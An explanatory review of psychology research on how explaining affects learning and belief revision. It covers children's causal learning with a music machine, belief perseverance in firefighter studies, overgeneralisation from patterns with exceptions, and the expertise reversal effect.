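Suppose a child starts out thinking that size is 9 times as likely as colour to be what makes the machine work. As in Study 3, colour then fits 8 of 8 blocks and size fits 6 of 8. Suppose also that even a true rule fails 10% of the time, perhaps because the machine is unreliable. The six blocks that fit both rules are equally likely under either, so they don't change the odds. Each of the other two had a 90% chance of turning out as it did if colour is the true rule and a 10% chance if size is, so each favours colour by 9 to 1. Together they favour it by 9 × 9, or 81 to 1. Dividing by the starting odds of 9 to 1 for size leaves colour ahead by 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

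If a true rule instead fails 30% of the time, each exception favours colour by only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, and the two together favour it by about 5.4 to 1. This doesn't outweigh the starting odds, so size remains more likely, with a probability of about 62%. The two rules would be equally likely if a true rule failed 25% of the time. Two children who start with the same belief and see the same blocks can therefore reasonably disagree if one trusts the machine more than the other.

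For Study 3, Walker and colleagues built a model of this kind from the predictions of another 18 five-year-olds, who saw the same blocks but predicted what each would do before it went on the machine. The best-fitting model gave a 51% starting probability to the rule that large blocks work the machine, divided the rest equally among small, blue and yellow blocks, and assumed that a true rule fails 6% of the time. Large size therefore starts about 3 to 1 ahead of blue, the correct colour. But because a true rule rarely fails, the two exceptions favour blue by (0.94/0.06)², or about 245 to 1, and an ideal learner would finish 98.7% sure of colour.

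The controls came closer to that than the explainers did. Walker and colleagues conclude that explaining made the children give their earlier beliefs more weight than the evidence warranted. (They compare the model with 83% for controls and 64% for explainers, which are the conference paper's figures for both ages. The five-year-olds' own figures, 89% and 61%, lead to the same conclusion.)

Explaining doesn't necessarily make children worse at weighing evidence in general. Walker and colleagues applied the model only to Study 3, but its starting beliefs can also be tried on Study 2, where colour and size fitted every block. Since the evidence there favoured neither, an ideal learner should keep the starting odds and choose size about 76% of the time. Explainers chose size 64% of the time and controls 36%, so the explainers were closer to the ideal. This is a rough comparison, because the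 colours were different and children may have had other expectations about silver and purple. But it suggests that the controls did well in Study 3 partly because they made little use of their beliefs about size, which happened to be misleading.

Some researchers also question whether Bayes' rule is the right standard. Walker and colleagues mention a proposal that Bayes' rule suits people who want to minimise their long-run errors, while favouring good explanations may suit people who need to be mostly right soon. *How explanation guides belief change* also reports computer models in which departing from Bayes' rule may be rational. This doesn't seem to justify what the explainers in Study 3 did, since they had a rule in front of them that had never failed.

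### The pull of a mechanism

Walker and colleagues suggest that explainers may have kept to their belief about size both because it seemed to apply broadly and because it gave them a sense of how the machine worked. A child can imagine a large, heavy block starting the tune by pressing on something inside the box, but there is no obvious way for a blue stripe to do so.

Other experiments with children show that explaining directs attention to how things work and away from other details. Legare and Lombrozo (2014), in *Selective effects of explanation on learning during early childhood*, showed 95 children aged three to five a toy with five interlocking gears, in which turning a crank made a fan spin. The children then had 40 seconds, which half used to say how the toy worked and half used to look at it. The experimenter secretly removed a gear. Children had to pick a replacement that would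 make the toy work, pick the gear that matched the missing one's colour, and rebuild the whole toy.

Children who explained averaged 1.04 out of 2 on the tasks that depended on how the toy worked, compared with 0.49 for children who only looked at it. On the colours and decorative parts, the explainers averaged 0.46 and the others 0.89. The explainers did worse on these details only among the three- and four-year-olds, so older children may be able to learn how something works without learning less about how it looks.

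Since the children who looked at the toy didn't have to speak, talking could have caused some of the difference. In a second study, Legare and Lombrozo asked 87 children aged three to six either to explain the toy or to describe it. Children explained about equally often after either request, perhaps because children that young don't distinguish the two, so the researchers compared them by what they said. Again, those who had explained did better on how the toy worked (1.71 against 0.80), and 32 of 38 then built a new working machine from other parts, compared with 27 of the 49 who hadn't explained. The two groups did about equally well on the details. As in the circulation study, though, the learners chose whether to explain, so the comparison can't show that explaining caused the difference.

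The gears were in plain view, so a child who concentrated on the mechanism learned something true. Concentrating on the mechanism can mislead learners who have to imagine it. In *Are self-explanations always beneficial?*, Kuhn and Katz (2009) had schoolchildren predict outcomes that depended on several factors. Some also had to explain why they thought each factor would or wouldn't matter. Later, these children were worse than the others at basing claims on the evidence. They tended to describe how a factor might produce the outcome, and were less likely to point out whether the outcome had varied with the factor (covariation).

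In *The Broad Reach of Multivariable Thinking*, Kuhn and Modrek argue that people prefer mechanisms because mechanisms give them a feeling of understanding, whether or not the mechanisms are correct. An account of how something could happen can then override evidence about what does happen. The preference also appears when people judge explanations someone else wrote. In *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, participants rated explanations more highly when covariation was stronger, but covariation affected these ratings less than it affected their judgments about whether one thing caused another.

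One possible reason for Kuhn and Katz's result is that the children explained their own predictions, which were often wrong. Siegler (1995) found that five-year-olds who explained correct answers to number problems later solved more new problems than those who explained their own answers, who did no better than children who were only told whether they were right. But the children in Study 3 of the music machine explained what had really happened, and they still leaned towards size. Having learners explain true observations evidently doesn't ensure that they will draw the right lesson.

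Explaining does not always get in the way of evidence about covariation. In Modrek and Kuhn's (2024) *Integrating Explanation and Evidence in Belief Revision*, 109 adolescents searched a database to check their beliefs about which factors made a difference. According to Modrek's longer summary, some gave explanations before and after the search, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Both groups that explained were better at revising their beliefs than the group that did not. At most a tenth of the adolescents compared cases that differed in a single factor, so the improvement was not due to good testing. Most looked for good outcomes and credited whatever factors often came with them.

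These results contrast with those of Kuhn and Katz, although Kuhn worked on both studies. The adolescents were older than Kuhn and Katz's participants, and both groups of explainers had to account for their conclusions after examining the data. This may have made the data harder to set aside, but neither study establishes that it caused the difference in results.

### When exceptions change a belief

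In *The role of anomalous data in knowledge acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) distinguished seven ways of responding to an anomaly, a case that doesn't fit what someone believes. A person can ignore it, reject it as an error, treat it as outside what the theory covers, leave it for later, reinterpret it so that it fits, or adjust some minor part of the theory. Only the seventh response involves giving up the theory for another.

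The children's explanations in Study 3 show several of these possibilities. Size was the most common explanation for the first four blocks, which fitted both rules. When the two exceptions appeared, 44% of the explainers switched to colour. The last two blocks fitted both rules again, and size explanations became more common. Four children said from the start that the blocks had something hidden inside, such as batteries or magnets. That would account for any outcome, so they never had to change their minds.

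Explaining an anomaly away can be reasonable. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus didn't follow the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and then found Neptune. Gershman (2019) uses this example to argue, in Bayesian terms, that people can rationally resist contrary evidence if they have strong reasons for their main belief and can think of an additional assumption that would make the anomaly likely. A schoolchild who blames a faulty machine is reasoning in the same way, and whether the excuse is good depends on how likely machines are to be faulty.

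One anomaly is easier to excuse than several, and Williams, Walker and Lombrozo tested whether this changes the effect of explaining in *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies*. They asked 275 adults online to work out how a university ranked students from different courses. The correct method was to take how far each student's mark was above the class average and divide it by the typical spread of marks in that class. Most people find other methods more natural, such as ranking students by their marks alone.

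Suppose Sarah scores 85 in a class with an average of 79, where marks typically lie 8 points from the average. Tom scores 69 in a class with an average of 65, where they typically lie 3 points from it. Sarah has the higher mark and is further above average, by 6 points to Tom's 4. But her lead is only 0.75 times the typical distance in her class, and Tom's is 1.33 times the distance in his, so the university ranks Tom higher. (The paper's own example uses these numbers but appears to have the rankings the wrong way round.)

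Participants studied five ranked pairs for 90 seconds each, either explaining the ranking or writing down their thoughts. The correct ranking method fitted all five pairs, but either one or four of them, depending on the participant, contradicted the more natural methods. Williams and colleagues measured how much participants then improved at ranking new pairs on which the methods disagreed.

With four anomalies, people who explained improved more than those who wrote down their thoughts. With one, they improved slightly less, but the difference was not reliable. Only the explainers learned more from four anomalies than from one, even though four of the five examples contradicted what the other group probably believed too. Williams and colleagues suggest that someone who explains a single odd ranking may put it down to a clerical error or an unusually hard course. Such explanations become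 less believable with each additional odd ranking.

The earlier arithmetic shows why the number of anomalies should matter. If a true rule fails 10% of the time, one anomaly favours the alternative by 9 to 1, just enough to cancel starting odds of 9 to 1 for the old belief. Four favour it by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Even if a true rule fails 30% of the time, four anomalies favour the alternative by about 30 to 1, enough to overturn the old belief, but after only one the old belief is still much more likely. The explainers' behaviour was at least broadly consistent with this pattern.

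These results fit fairly well with those from the music machine. In Study 3, a quarter of the cases were exceptions, and explaining protected the children's belief. In the ranking task, explaining had no clear effect when a fifth of the cases were exceptions, but it helped people change their minds when four fifths were. The experiments also differed in the participants' ages, the subject and how firmly people held their beliefs, so they don't show how many exceptions it takes for explaining to help people change their minds. Williams and colleagues expect explaining to preserve beliefs more often when people hold them strongly.

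Evidence also suggests that people try to explain a contradiction before settling on what to believe. *Young children revise explanations in response to new evidence* reports that children were more likely to start by explaining an outcome that contradicted their beliefs than one that agreed with them, and that they revised those explanations when they received new evidence. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which adults consistently preferred to resolve contradictions by revising their beliefs based on explanations. People who first explain an anomaly away may therefore revise that explanation if more evidence arrives.

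### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Learners may pay more attention to exceptions when they think counterfactually, which means considering how things would have turned out if something had been different. For example, they might be asked whether the music would have played if the same block had been yellow. To answer, they have to separate the block's colour from its size, whereas they can answer "why did it play?" by naming just one plausible cause.

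Engle and Walker (2021), in *Thinking counterfactually supports children's evidence evaluation in causal learning*, compared asking five-year-olds to consider alternative outcomes with asking them to explain. When the hypothesis that fitted the most evidence conflicted with their prior beliefs, children who considered alternative outcomes favoured the evidence, while those who explained relied on their beliefs. Counterfactual prompts also helped children choose the better-supported cause when they had no prior belief to overcome.

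The question may matter partly because explaining helps people come up with hypotheses. Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, had 86 students work out which fishing lures caught fish. The lures that worked all had a pointed shape at the bottom. Students who explained were more likely to find this rule than students who described the lures, but explaining made no difference when everyone rated six possible rules with the evidence in view. If this holds more widely, explaining affects learning mainly by bringing certain ideas to mind, and learners who never think of the right idea may still recognise it when they see it.

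The fishing task, however, involved no conflict, since people would expect pointed things to catch fish. In Study 3 of the music machine, as in the robot experiment with enlarged features, explaining still affected which of two familiar patterns people used. With the music machine, a counterfactual question may help because it makes children consider the two patterns separately when only one can be right.

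## When does explaining leave people with less accurate beliefs?

The children who explained the music machine made mistakes because they already had a misleading belief about size. Explaining can also cause errors in people who start with no particular opinion. Some of the evidence concerns patterns with exceptions, and some concerns how confident people become in whatever they just explained. Nearly all of it comes from studies of self-explanation, in which people usually explained something the experimenters chose.

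### Patterns with exceptions

In the experiments on overgeneralising mentioned earlier, Williams and colleagues first had 240 people learn to sort ten vehicles into two kinds, Dax and Kez, from written descriptions. Each vehicle had its own colour, a feature that suggested a climate, and three details that didn't help with sorting, such as the number of doors. A Dax might drive on glaciers or come from Norway, while a Kez might drive in jungles or have light insulation. People could sort the vehicles by memorising all ten colours or by learning one pattern, that Daxes suit cold places and Kezes suit hot ones.

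For half the participants, the climate pattern fitted all ten vehicles. For the others, the researchers swapped the climate features of a randomly chosen pair of vehicles in each round, so the pattern sorted eight correctly and only the colours could sort all ten. After each guess, participants saw the right answer and had seven seconds to explain aloud why the vehicle might be of that kind, or to say whatever they were thinking. They continued until they had sorted a whole round correctly or completed 15 rounds.

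When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the participants who explained never sorted a whole round correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Without exceptions, those who explained seemed to learn slightly faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

In later tests, explainers made fewer errors than the others when they saw a climate feature alone (by 0.40 standard deviations) and more when they saw a colour alone (by 0.31). They knew less about the colours even when the climate pattern had no exceptions, so exceptions can't have caused the difference. When a colour indicated one kind and a climate feature the other, explainers more often chose the kind that the climate feature indicated.

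Explaining seems to have shifted learning away from individual vehicles and towards what they had in common, which extra attention alone would not do. Williams and colleagues point out that the request to explain did not mention patterns. It was about one vehicle at a time, so it might have drawn attention to whatever was special about that vehicle. They had to infer this mechanism from the tests because a computer error destroyed almost all the recordings of what people said.

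Whether the shift is harmful depends on what the knowledge is for. Knowing that the red vehicle is a Dax doesn't help with a new vehicle, but a pattern that is right 80% of the time would be quite useful. Williams and colleagues accept that ignoring exceptions can help when observations are noisy. They also cite an experiment by Needham and Begg that found a similar trade-off. People who explained the solutions to riddle-like problems did better on analogous problems than people who memorised the solutions, but they remembered the original examples less well.

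### Judging people by a pattern

The harm from explaining is easier to see when the individual cases are people. In their second experiment, Williams and colleagues asked 164 people to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Each description included a photograph, a name, an age and a personality trait. Age and personality each predicted who often gave, either perfectly or with two exceptions, but the photograph and name always identified the person.

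Some participants explained each person's behaviour as they studied. The others knew they would have to explain it later, so both groups received any hint that being asked to explain might give.

Over five rounds, explaining made no difference to the number of errors when the patterns were perfect. When the patterns had exceptions, participants who explained made 0.54 standard deviations more errors. The increase was clear for errors about people who broke a pattern but not for errors about people who fitted both patterns, though a direct test of whether it was larger for the exceptions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The increase had appeared by the second round and was still there in the fifth, although participants saw the right answer for the same ten people in every round.

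The evidence from a related experiment is weaker. In *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder gave 188 participants similar descriptions of people, but with only one pattern, based on whether a person was outgoing or reserved. The effect of explaining again depended on whether the pattern had exceptions. But the rise in errors on the two exceptions was not significant by itself (p = 0.085), faded with practice, and was not detectable on later tests. "Illusory" is also a strong word for a pattern that held for eight of the ten people described.

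Williams and colleagues suggest that people may believe in misleading patterns for longer outside the laboratory, where they seldom learn straight away that they have misjudged somebody. They think explaining may contribute to stereotypes and conspiracy theories in this way, but they didn't test that.

### When dissatisfaction with exceptions leads to a better rule

Exceptions might bother explainers because they make predictions fail, or because they spoil an otherwise simple rule. Kon and Lombrozo tried to find out which in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*. They showed adults eight imaginary creatures online, four that ate flies and four that ate crabs. All the fly-eaters had snouts that pointed up, and all the crab-eaters had snouts that pointed down. Most fly-eaters also lived on land and most crab-eaters in water. This pattern was easier to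 notice, but two creatures broke it.

In one version, the two exceptions had nothing in common. In the other, both were newborns, which were green and sat beside a nest, so a person could predict every creature's diet from its habitat by reversing the rule for newborns. If explainers only want correct predictions, they should then have had no more reason than anyone else to look for the snout rule.

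Across both versions, explainers found the snout rule more often than people who wrote down their thoughts, and the advantage did not differ reliably between versions. Kon and Lombrozo conclude that explainers want a simple rule without exceptions, not just perfect prediction. The support for this is thin, because among people who saw the newborns, the advantage was not significant in the first experiment (p = 0.17) or in a second that rewarded prediction more directly (p = 0.10). People also seemed less troubled by exceptions they could make sense of. On a seven-point scale, they rated the snout explanation 2.4 points above the habitat explanation when the exceptions were arbitrary, but only 1.2 points above it when the exceptions were newborns.

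In real life, learners often have no perfect rule to find. Kon and Lombrozo, in *Seeking Ideal Explanations in a Non-Ideal World*, therefore gave some of their 1,293 participants twelve objects that followed two rules imperfectly. An easily noticed rule fitted eight, and a subtler one fitted ten. About 15% of participants who explained found the subtler rule, compared with about 9% of those who wrote down their thoughts. Explaining did not make people less likely to report the easier rule.

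This benefit is small, and most explainers still missed the better rule. The difference barely reached significance, and Kon and Lombrozo had recruited more people after finding their first results inconclusive. Adding participants this way makes a chance result more likely than the p-value implies.

A dissatisfied learner could find a better rule for the objects by continuing to look, but the only complete solution for the vehicles was to remember ten colours, and explainers who kept looking for a pattern learned less about them. A learner who meets exceptions usually doesn't know whether there is a better rule to find.

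### Explanations that outlive their evidence

In the vehicle and charity experiments, the evidence for the pattern was real but imperfect. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, asked what happens when people learn that there was never any evidence. They adapted a method from Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, who gave students false reports of success or failure at an unfamiliar task. Even after students learned that the reports were random, the reports still influenced how they saw their own ability.

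Anderson and colleagues gave Stanford students the case histories of two trainee firefighters, one who later succeeded and one who failed. The histories included answers to a test of whether each trainee preferred risky or cautious choices. For half the students, the successful trainee had preferred risk, and for the rest, caution. In the first experiment, 60 students wrote an explanation of the relationship they saw between risk preference and success. Forty of them then read that the experimenters had made up the relationship and didn't know the true one.

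All the students later estimated how much more often successful firefighters would make risky choices than unsuccessful ones. Without the correction, those who had seen the risk-taker succeed put the difference at 51.8 percentage points, and those who had seen the cautious trainee succeed put it at −14.2. With the correction, the figures were 36.0 and −1.3. Anderson and colleagues say the students' theories survived "virtually intact", because the drop in the gap between the groups was not statistically significant. That overstates the result, since 57% to 71% of the gap survived, depending on the measure, and with only 10 or 20 students in a group, the test could easily have missed a real drop.

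Everyone in that experiment had explained, so a second experiment with 60 students tested whether explaining was responsible. The table shows the gap between students who had seen the risk-taker succeed and those who had seen the cautious trainee succeed. A larger gap means the invented cases had more influence.

| Measure | No correction, no explanation | Correction after explaining | Correction without explaining |
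|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in risky choices (points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| The same, for new test questions (points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predictions about four new trainees (largest possible gap 8) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

After the correction, students who had not written an explanation kept some of a belief that had no evidence behind it, and those who had written one kept more. The difference was significant for the three measures combined, but not for the first alone. Because every group that explained then received the correction, the experiment cannot show whether explaining made the belief harder to remove or made it stronger to begin with.

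Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. In interviews afterwards, the students described the correction accurately, and none of them doubted it. They still thought the relationship they had seen was the true one, whatever the correction said about the two cases. One student who had learned that risk-takers succeed warned the experimenters that they would never convince anybody of the opposite.

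Anderson and colleagues think that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. A student who has imagined a brave firefighter saving people from a burning building still has that reason to believe that risk-takers make better firefighters after the case histories are discredited. In the first experiment, students who gave a general reason like this held on to the belief more than those who only restated details of the two cases. In the second experiment, there was only a weak tendency in the same direction.

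Keeping such a belief is sometimes reasonable, since someone who reads a fictitious case might correctly realise that firefighters have to take risks. But the other students thought just as readily of a firefighter who rushes into danger and gets people killed. Risk-taking cannot be both more helpful and less helpful than people would otherwise have thought, so explaining must have made at least one group's beliefs less accurate.

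### Confidence in what one has explained

Explaining can affect what people believe even when they have seen no evidence, real or invented. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 experiment in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, they afterwards thought it more likely to happen. Researchers have found similar effects with elections, sports and people's predictions about themselves, and in one study the added confidence was still there a week later. More recently, Tešić and Hahn have described the finding that providing an explanation for an event increases confidence in it as consistent.

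Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such studies and proposed a reason. To explain a possibility, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it could account for what they know. They then see the problem in terms of that possibility, interpret the evidence in its favour and look for more supporting evidence, but don't do the same for the alternatives. If Koehler is right, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true, not just explaining it, should raise their confidence in it. Imagining a possibility does have a similar effect.

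The subsumptive constraints account concerns how people search for and choose patterns. In these studies, though, the experimenter chose the hypothesis, and people only had to make a case for it.

### Explaining a different outcome

Anderson and colleagues suggested having people explain the opposite relationship as well. Anderson later tested this remedy in *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*, along with a version in which people explained both possibilities before seeing any information. Hirt and Markman report that both methods reduced the bias. Considering the opposite has also helped reduce overconfidence in general, which can be severe. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite research in which answers that people called absolutely certain were wrong about 20% of the time.

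Hirt and Markman tested whether the second explanation has to be for the opposite outcome. They gave 307 students a version of the firefighter task in which each trainee had made two risky choices and two cautious ones, so the cases showed no relationship. Students explained one possible relationship, two, or none, and then estimated the true correlation on a scale from −1 to 1.

| What students explained | Average estimate |
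|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers do worse | −0.17 |
| Why risk-taking makes no difference | 0.29 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 0.65 |
| Any two of these, in either order | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Explaining a second relationship, even one that wasn't the opposite of the first, removed the whole effect of explaining the first. Students who had explained two relationships were as confident in their estimates as everyone else, so they weren't just confused and choosing a safe answer. When they gave reasons, they often mentioned a relationship they hadn't been asked to explain. Hirt and Markman infer that the second explanation makes people realise the matter is less predictable than they thought, and that they then consider further possibilities on their own.

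In a second study that supports this, 548 students read about two football teams and explained who might win an upcoming game. Explaining both a narrow win and an easy win for the same team removed the bias towards that team, even though the students still remembered more facts in its favour. Their judgments therefore can't have depended only on which facts came to mind most easily.

The remedy of explaining an alternative outcome fails if that outcome is too far-fetched. In a third study, 115 baseball followers judged the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division in 1993. The average estimate was 46% among those who explained nothing and 69% among those who explained an Expos win. It was 45% among people who then also explained a win by the St. Louis Cardinals, and 51% among those who also explained a win by the Chicago Cubs. But it was 64% among those who also explained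 a win by the Florida Marlins, a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last.

This is a serious limit for people with firm beliefs, who presumably find most alternatives implausible. They may need someone to point out a good one, which a chatbot that just agrees with them won't do.

The remedy also only returns people to what they would have believed without explaining. In the firefighter study, that was a correlation of 0.32, although the cases they saw showed none. Students apparently already believed that firefighters should take risks, and explaining two possibilities did not change that belief.

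### Which errors depend on prior beliefs

The firefighter experiments suggest that explaining a claim can increase people's confidence in it even when they had no prior belief in its favour. Students in Anderson and colleagues' control group, who saw neither trainee's record of success, tended to expect risk-takers to do better. Yet explaining strengthened the belief that risk-takers do worse as well as the belief that they do better.

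Overgeneralising doesn't seem to require a favourable belief either. In the charity experiment with 164 people, Williams and colleagues reversed the patterns for some participants, so that the outgoing people were generous in one version and ungenerous in the other. Reversing the patterns made no difference to the results. In the experiment with 188 people, the direction appeared to matter, but its effect differed between students and people recruited online. The researchers suggest that the two groups may have had different ideas about who gives to charity.

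But explainers need enough knowledge to see the pattern. "Drives on glaciers", "made in Norway" and "has treads" have nothing in common for somebody who doesn't associate them with cold. Williams and colleagues expect explaining to have little effect on learners who lack the knowledge to think of a plausible pattern. Learners who do see the pattern have true knowledge and go wrong by relying too heavily on a pattern it helps them see, whereas with the music machine the belief itself was wrong.

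Knowing more about the subject seems to protect people from overconfidence. Among the baseball followers who explained only an Expos win, those who scored higher on a test of baseball knowledge gave the Expos a lower chance of winning (a correlation of −0.41). That could just mean that people who knew more about baseball thought less of the Expos. The football study is more informative because its students explained wins by either team, and whichever team the explanation favoured, it had less effect on students who knew more about football.

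## Do learners who know more gain more from explanations, or less?

Knowing about football seemed to protect students from overconfidence, but it is less clear whether knowledge helps people learn from a good explanation. Beginners have more to learn from an explanation, but they are also less able to produce a good one or follow someone else's. Which matters more seems to depend partly on who does the explaining.

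### When learners produce the explanation

In 2018, education researchers pooled 69 comparisons of learners who were prompted to explain with learners who were not, covering 5,917 people. On average, the prompts raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move a learner from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 71st. The benefit ranged from 0.43 standard deviations in high schools to 0.68 in professional training, but it did not differ reliably between levels of schooling.

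This doesn't show that prior knowledge makes no difference, because an undergraduate can know less about a subject than a keen schoolchild. The meta-analysis divided the studies in 20 ways, such as by subject, type of prompt and length of session, but never by how much the learners knew. Its average may also be somewhat too high. The benefit was 0.72 in the 16 comparisons where learners who explained spent longer on the material, and 0.41 in the five where both groups spent the same time, though that difference could be chance. Another meta-analysis, of mathematics learning, found small to moderate benefits on immediate tests but much less evidence that they last or occur in ordinary classrooms.

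Individual studies support both answers. Renkl's and McNamara's results, mentioned earlier, suggested that learners who know less gain more. But some kinds of explaining require prior knowledge. Große and Renkl (2007) and Yeh and colleagues (2010) had learners explain why correct solutions were right and why incorrect ones were wrong. This worked better than explaining only correct solutions, but only for learners who already knew enough about the subject.

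In 2017, reviewers of experiments in which prompts had failed or backfired proposed four limits on self-explanation:

- It suits subjects with general rules and few exceptions. When Wylie and colleagues had adults learning English explain examples of correct grammar, the explainers became better at stating the rules but no better at applying them, although they had spent much longer studying.
- Explaining one's own ideas can reduce learning if those ideas are wrong, as in Kuhn and Katz's study.
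- A prompt directs attention to one thing at the expense of others. Große and Renkl (2006) asked students to compare two methods of solving the same problem, and the students understood the material less well than those who simply studied the examples.
- Other methods may do as well or better. Larsen and colleagues found that medical students remembered more after six months if they had explained the material than if they had only studied it, but repeated testing helped much more.

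Explaining one's own ideas can also help when those ideas are right. Gagné and Smith (1962) gave high-school boys some easy problems and asked some of the boys to give a reason for each move. The boys usually solved these problems correctly, and those who had given reasons did better on harder problems than those who had not.

### How worked examples improve explanations

Less knowledgeable learners might gain more from explaining if they had help doing it well. Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, studied this with 115 university students who worked on six statistics problems for 45 minutes. Each problem described a researcher's question and asked how to answer it statistically. The researchers randomly assigned 57 students to also see worked solutions, which linked details of the case to statistical concepts,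 and 58 to see only the problems. Everyone had to justify their answers in writing, so the experiment compared explaining with more help to explaining with less.

The researchers scored the written explanations out of 54, mainly on whether they used details of the case to justify statistical choices. They then estimated how much of the benefit of worked examples came through better explanations and how much in other ways. The next table shows both estimates, in points on a 26-point test, by students' scores before the lesson.

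| Score before the lesson (out of 26) | Benefit through better explanations | Benefit in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.63 | 1.42 |
| 4.3 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 7.0 | 0.25 | −0.41 |

The benefit that worked examples brought by improving students' explanations was smaller for students who knew more, and it was no longer statistically significant at a prior knowledge score of 7.0. The examples' other benefits fell more steeply, to a negative figure that could easily be due to chance. Students who knew more tended to write better explanations (a correlation of 0.29), so the worked examples seem to have been most helpful to students who would otherwise have struggled to write good ones.

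These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit through better explanations runs from 0.04 to 1.31 at the lowest level of knowledge and from −0.22 to 0.99 at the highest, so the two ranges largely overlap. An earlier study of the same question, with 74 students and half as many problems, found no benefit through better explanations at any level. Bichler and colleagues trust their own result more because they had more students and a better measure, but they say that even their sample was smaller than they wanted. The students in the bottom row knew more than their classmates, but they had answered only about a quarter of the first test correctly, so the study provides little evidence about people who have mastered a subject.

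### When learners receive the explanation

The evidence is clearer for help from someone else. Since the late 1990s, researchers have found that help that benefits beginners can stop helping learners who know more, or can harm them. They call this the expertise reversal effect.

The newest meta-analysis of the effect, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), covers 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, learners with little prior knowledge did 0.51 standard deviations better with more support than with less, while those with more prior knowledge did 0.43 worse. The difference between these effects, 0.93, is a large interaction. The interaction was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. There were few studies of primary schools.

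"Support" in these studies includes worked examples and other structured teaching as well as explanations, so the figures show the effect of help in general and only suggest the effect of explanations given to learners. Narrower evidence points the same way. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* (Kuldas, Satyen and colleagues, 2014) reviews research by van Gog and colleagues in which worked examples that explained the reason for each step could be more efficient than examples that only showed the steps. This held only early in learning, and the reasons could later become useless or even harmful.

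The other evidence comes from *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), an experiment with 93 students that varied explanations and knowledge independently. All the students read an introduction to statistical data analysis and used a computer program on the subject. The "experts" were students whose introduction contained extra examples and illustrations. Some students in each group also received explanations. These had opposite effects on the "experts" and the other students on a test of applying the material to new problems, but not on a test of remembering it.

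The students did not choose their group, which avoided the weakness of the early classroom studies, where the "experts" were also the keener or abler students. The "experts" here had only read a better introduction, yet a reversal still appeared. This suggests that an explanation can become unhelpful well before a learner becomes an expert in the ordinary sense.

This could be one reason why explanations given to learners often seem to achieve little on average. A 2010 meta-analysis of 21 experiments found that adding such explanations to worked examples had minimal benefits, though they helped more with concepts than with procedures. A small average can hide opposite effects. For example, if half the learners gained 0.51 standard deviations from extra help and the other half lost 0.43, the average benefit would be only 0.04. The meta-analysis doesn't establish that this happened. The explanations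 may instead have been poor, or the learners may have skimmed them.

Some studies find that learners who know more gain more. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites a study in which worked examples of mathematical argument helped students with more prior knowledge the most, possibly because they could tell which details mattered. A learner presumably has to know something to make use of an explanation. Explanations may therefore help more as people learn enough to follow them, then less as people come to know what they contain. If so, two studies that compare "low" and "high" knowledge could get opposite results because one tested complete beginners and the other tested students further along.

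### Why unneeded help might do harm

Cognitive load theory offers the usual answer to why an explanation might make someone who already knows its content learn less, rather than simply not help. The theory concerns the limits of working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine information while thinking. Kuldas and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can process only about four new items at a time and lose nearly all of them within about twenty seconds unless they rehearse them. People who understand how several facts fit together can get around this limit by treating those facts as one item.

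In the earlier physics example, a block hangs from three strings. A beginner may not see why the solution starts from the knot, so it helps to explain that all three strings pull on it. A physics graduate sees this immediately, but if the explanation is on the page, they still have to read it, match it to what they know and check that it adds nothing. This uses mental capacity that could have gone into the rest of the problem. *Rethinking pre-training* attributes the expertise reversal effect to this redundancy, and Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, argues that a method that reduces the load on beginners may have negative consequences for people who know more.

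An experiment by Leung, Low and Sweller fits part of this account. Adding a long verbal explanation to a mathematical equation did not help advanced students, who could understand the equation by itself. But a lack of benefit is weaker evidence than harm would be. Load is also hard to measure. Researchers often ask people to rate their effort or the task's difficulty on a nine-point scale, but Kuldas and colleagues point out that perceived difficulty can reflect motivation as well as load.

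Motivation alone might also explain the harm. Learning and the Brain raises the possibility that extra support makes beginners feel more competent but makes knowledgeable students feel less free to work their own way. Bored students may stop paying attention well before their working memory is overloaded.

A third possibility is that a complete explanation removes the learner's reason to produce one. In 1996, McNamara and colleagues gave students science texts that differed in how fully they spelled out the connections between ideas. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the fuller version. Those who knew more did better with the sparser one on questions that required inference or problem solving, though not on those that mainly tested memory of the text. McNamara and colleagues suggested that the gaps made knowledgeable readers work out the connections for themselves,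 which beginners lack the knowledge to do.

On this view, the effect of an explanation depends on what it replaces, which is confusion for a beginner but may be self-explanation for a knowledgeable reader. Unlike the overload account, this view implies that the fuller text harmed knowledgeable readers by making their task too easy. The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If the problem is overload, letting readers skip the explanation should help. If the problem is that they stop thinking, they may do better if they have to attempt an explanation before seeing one.

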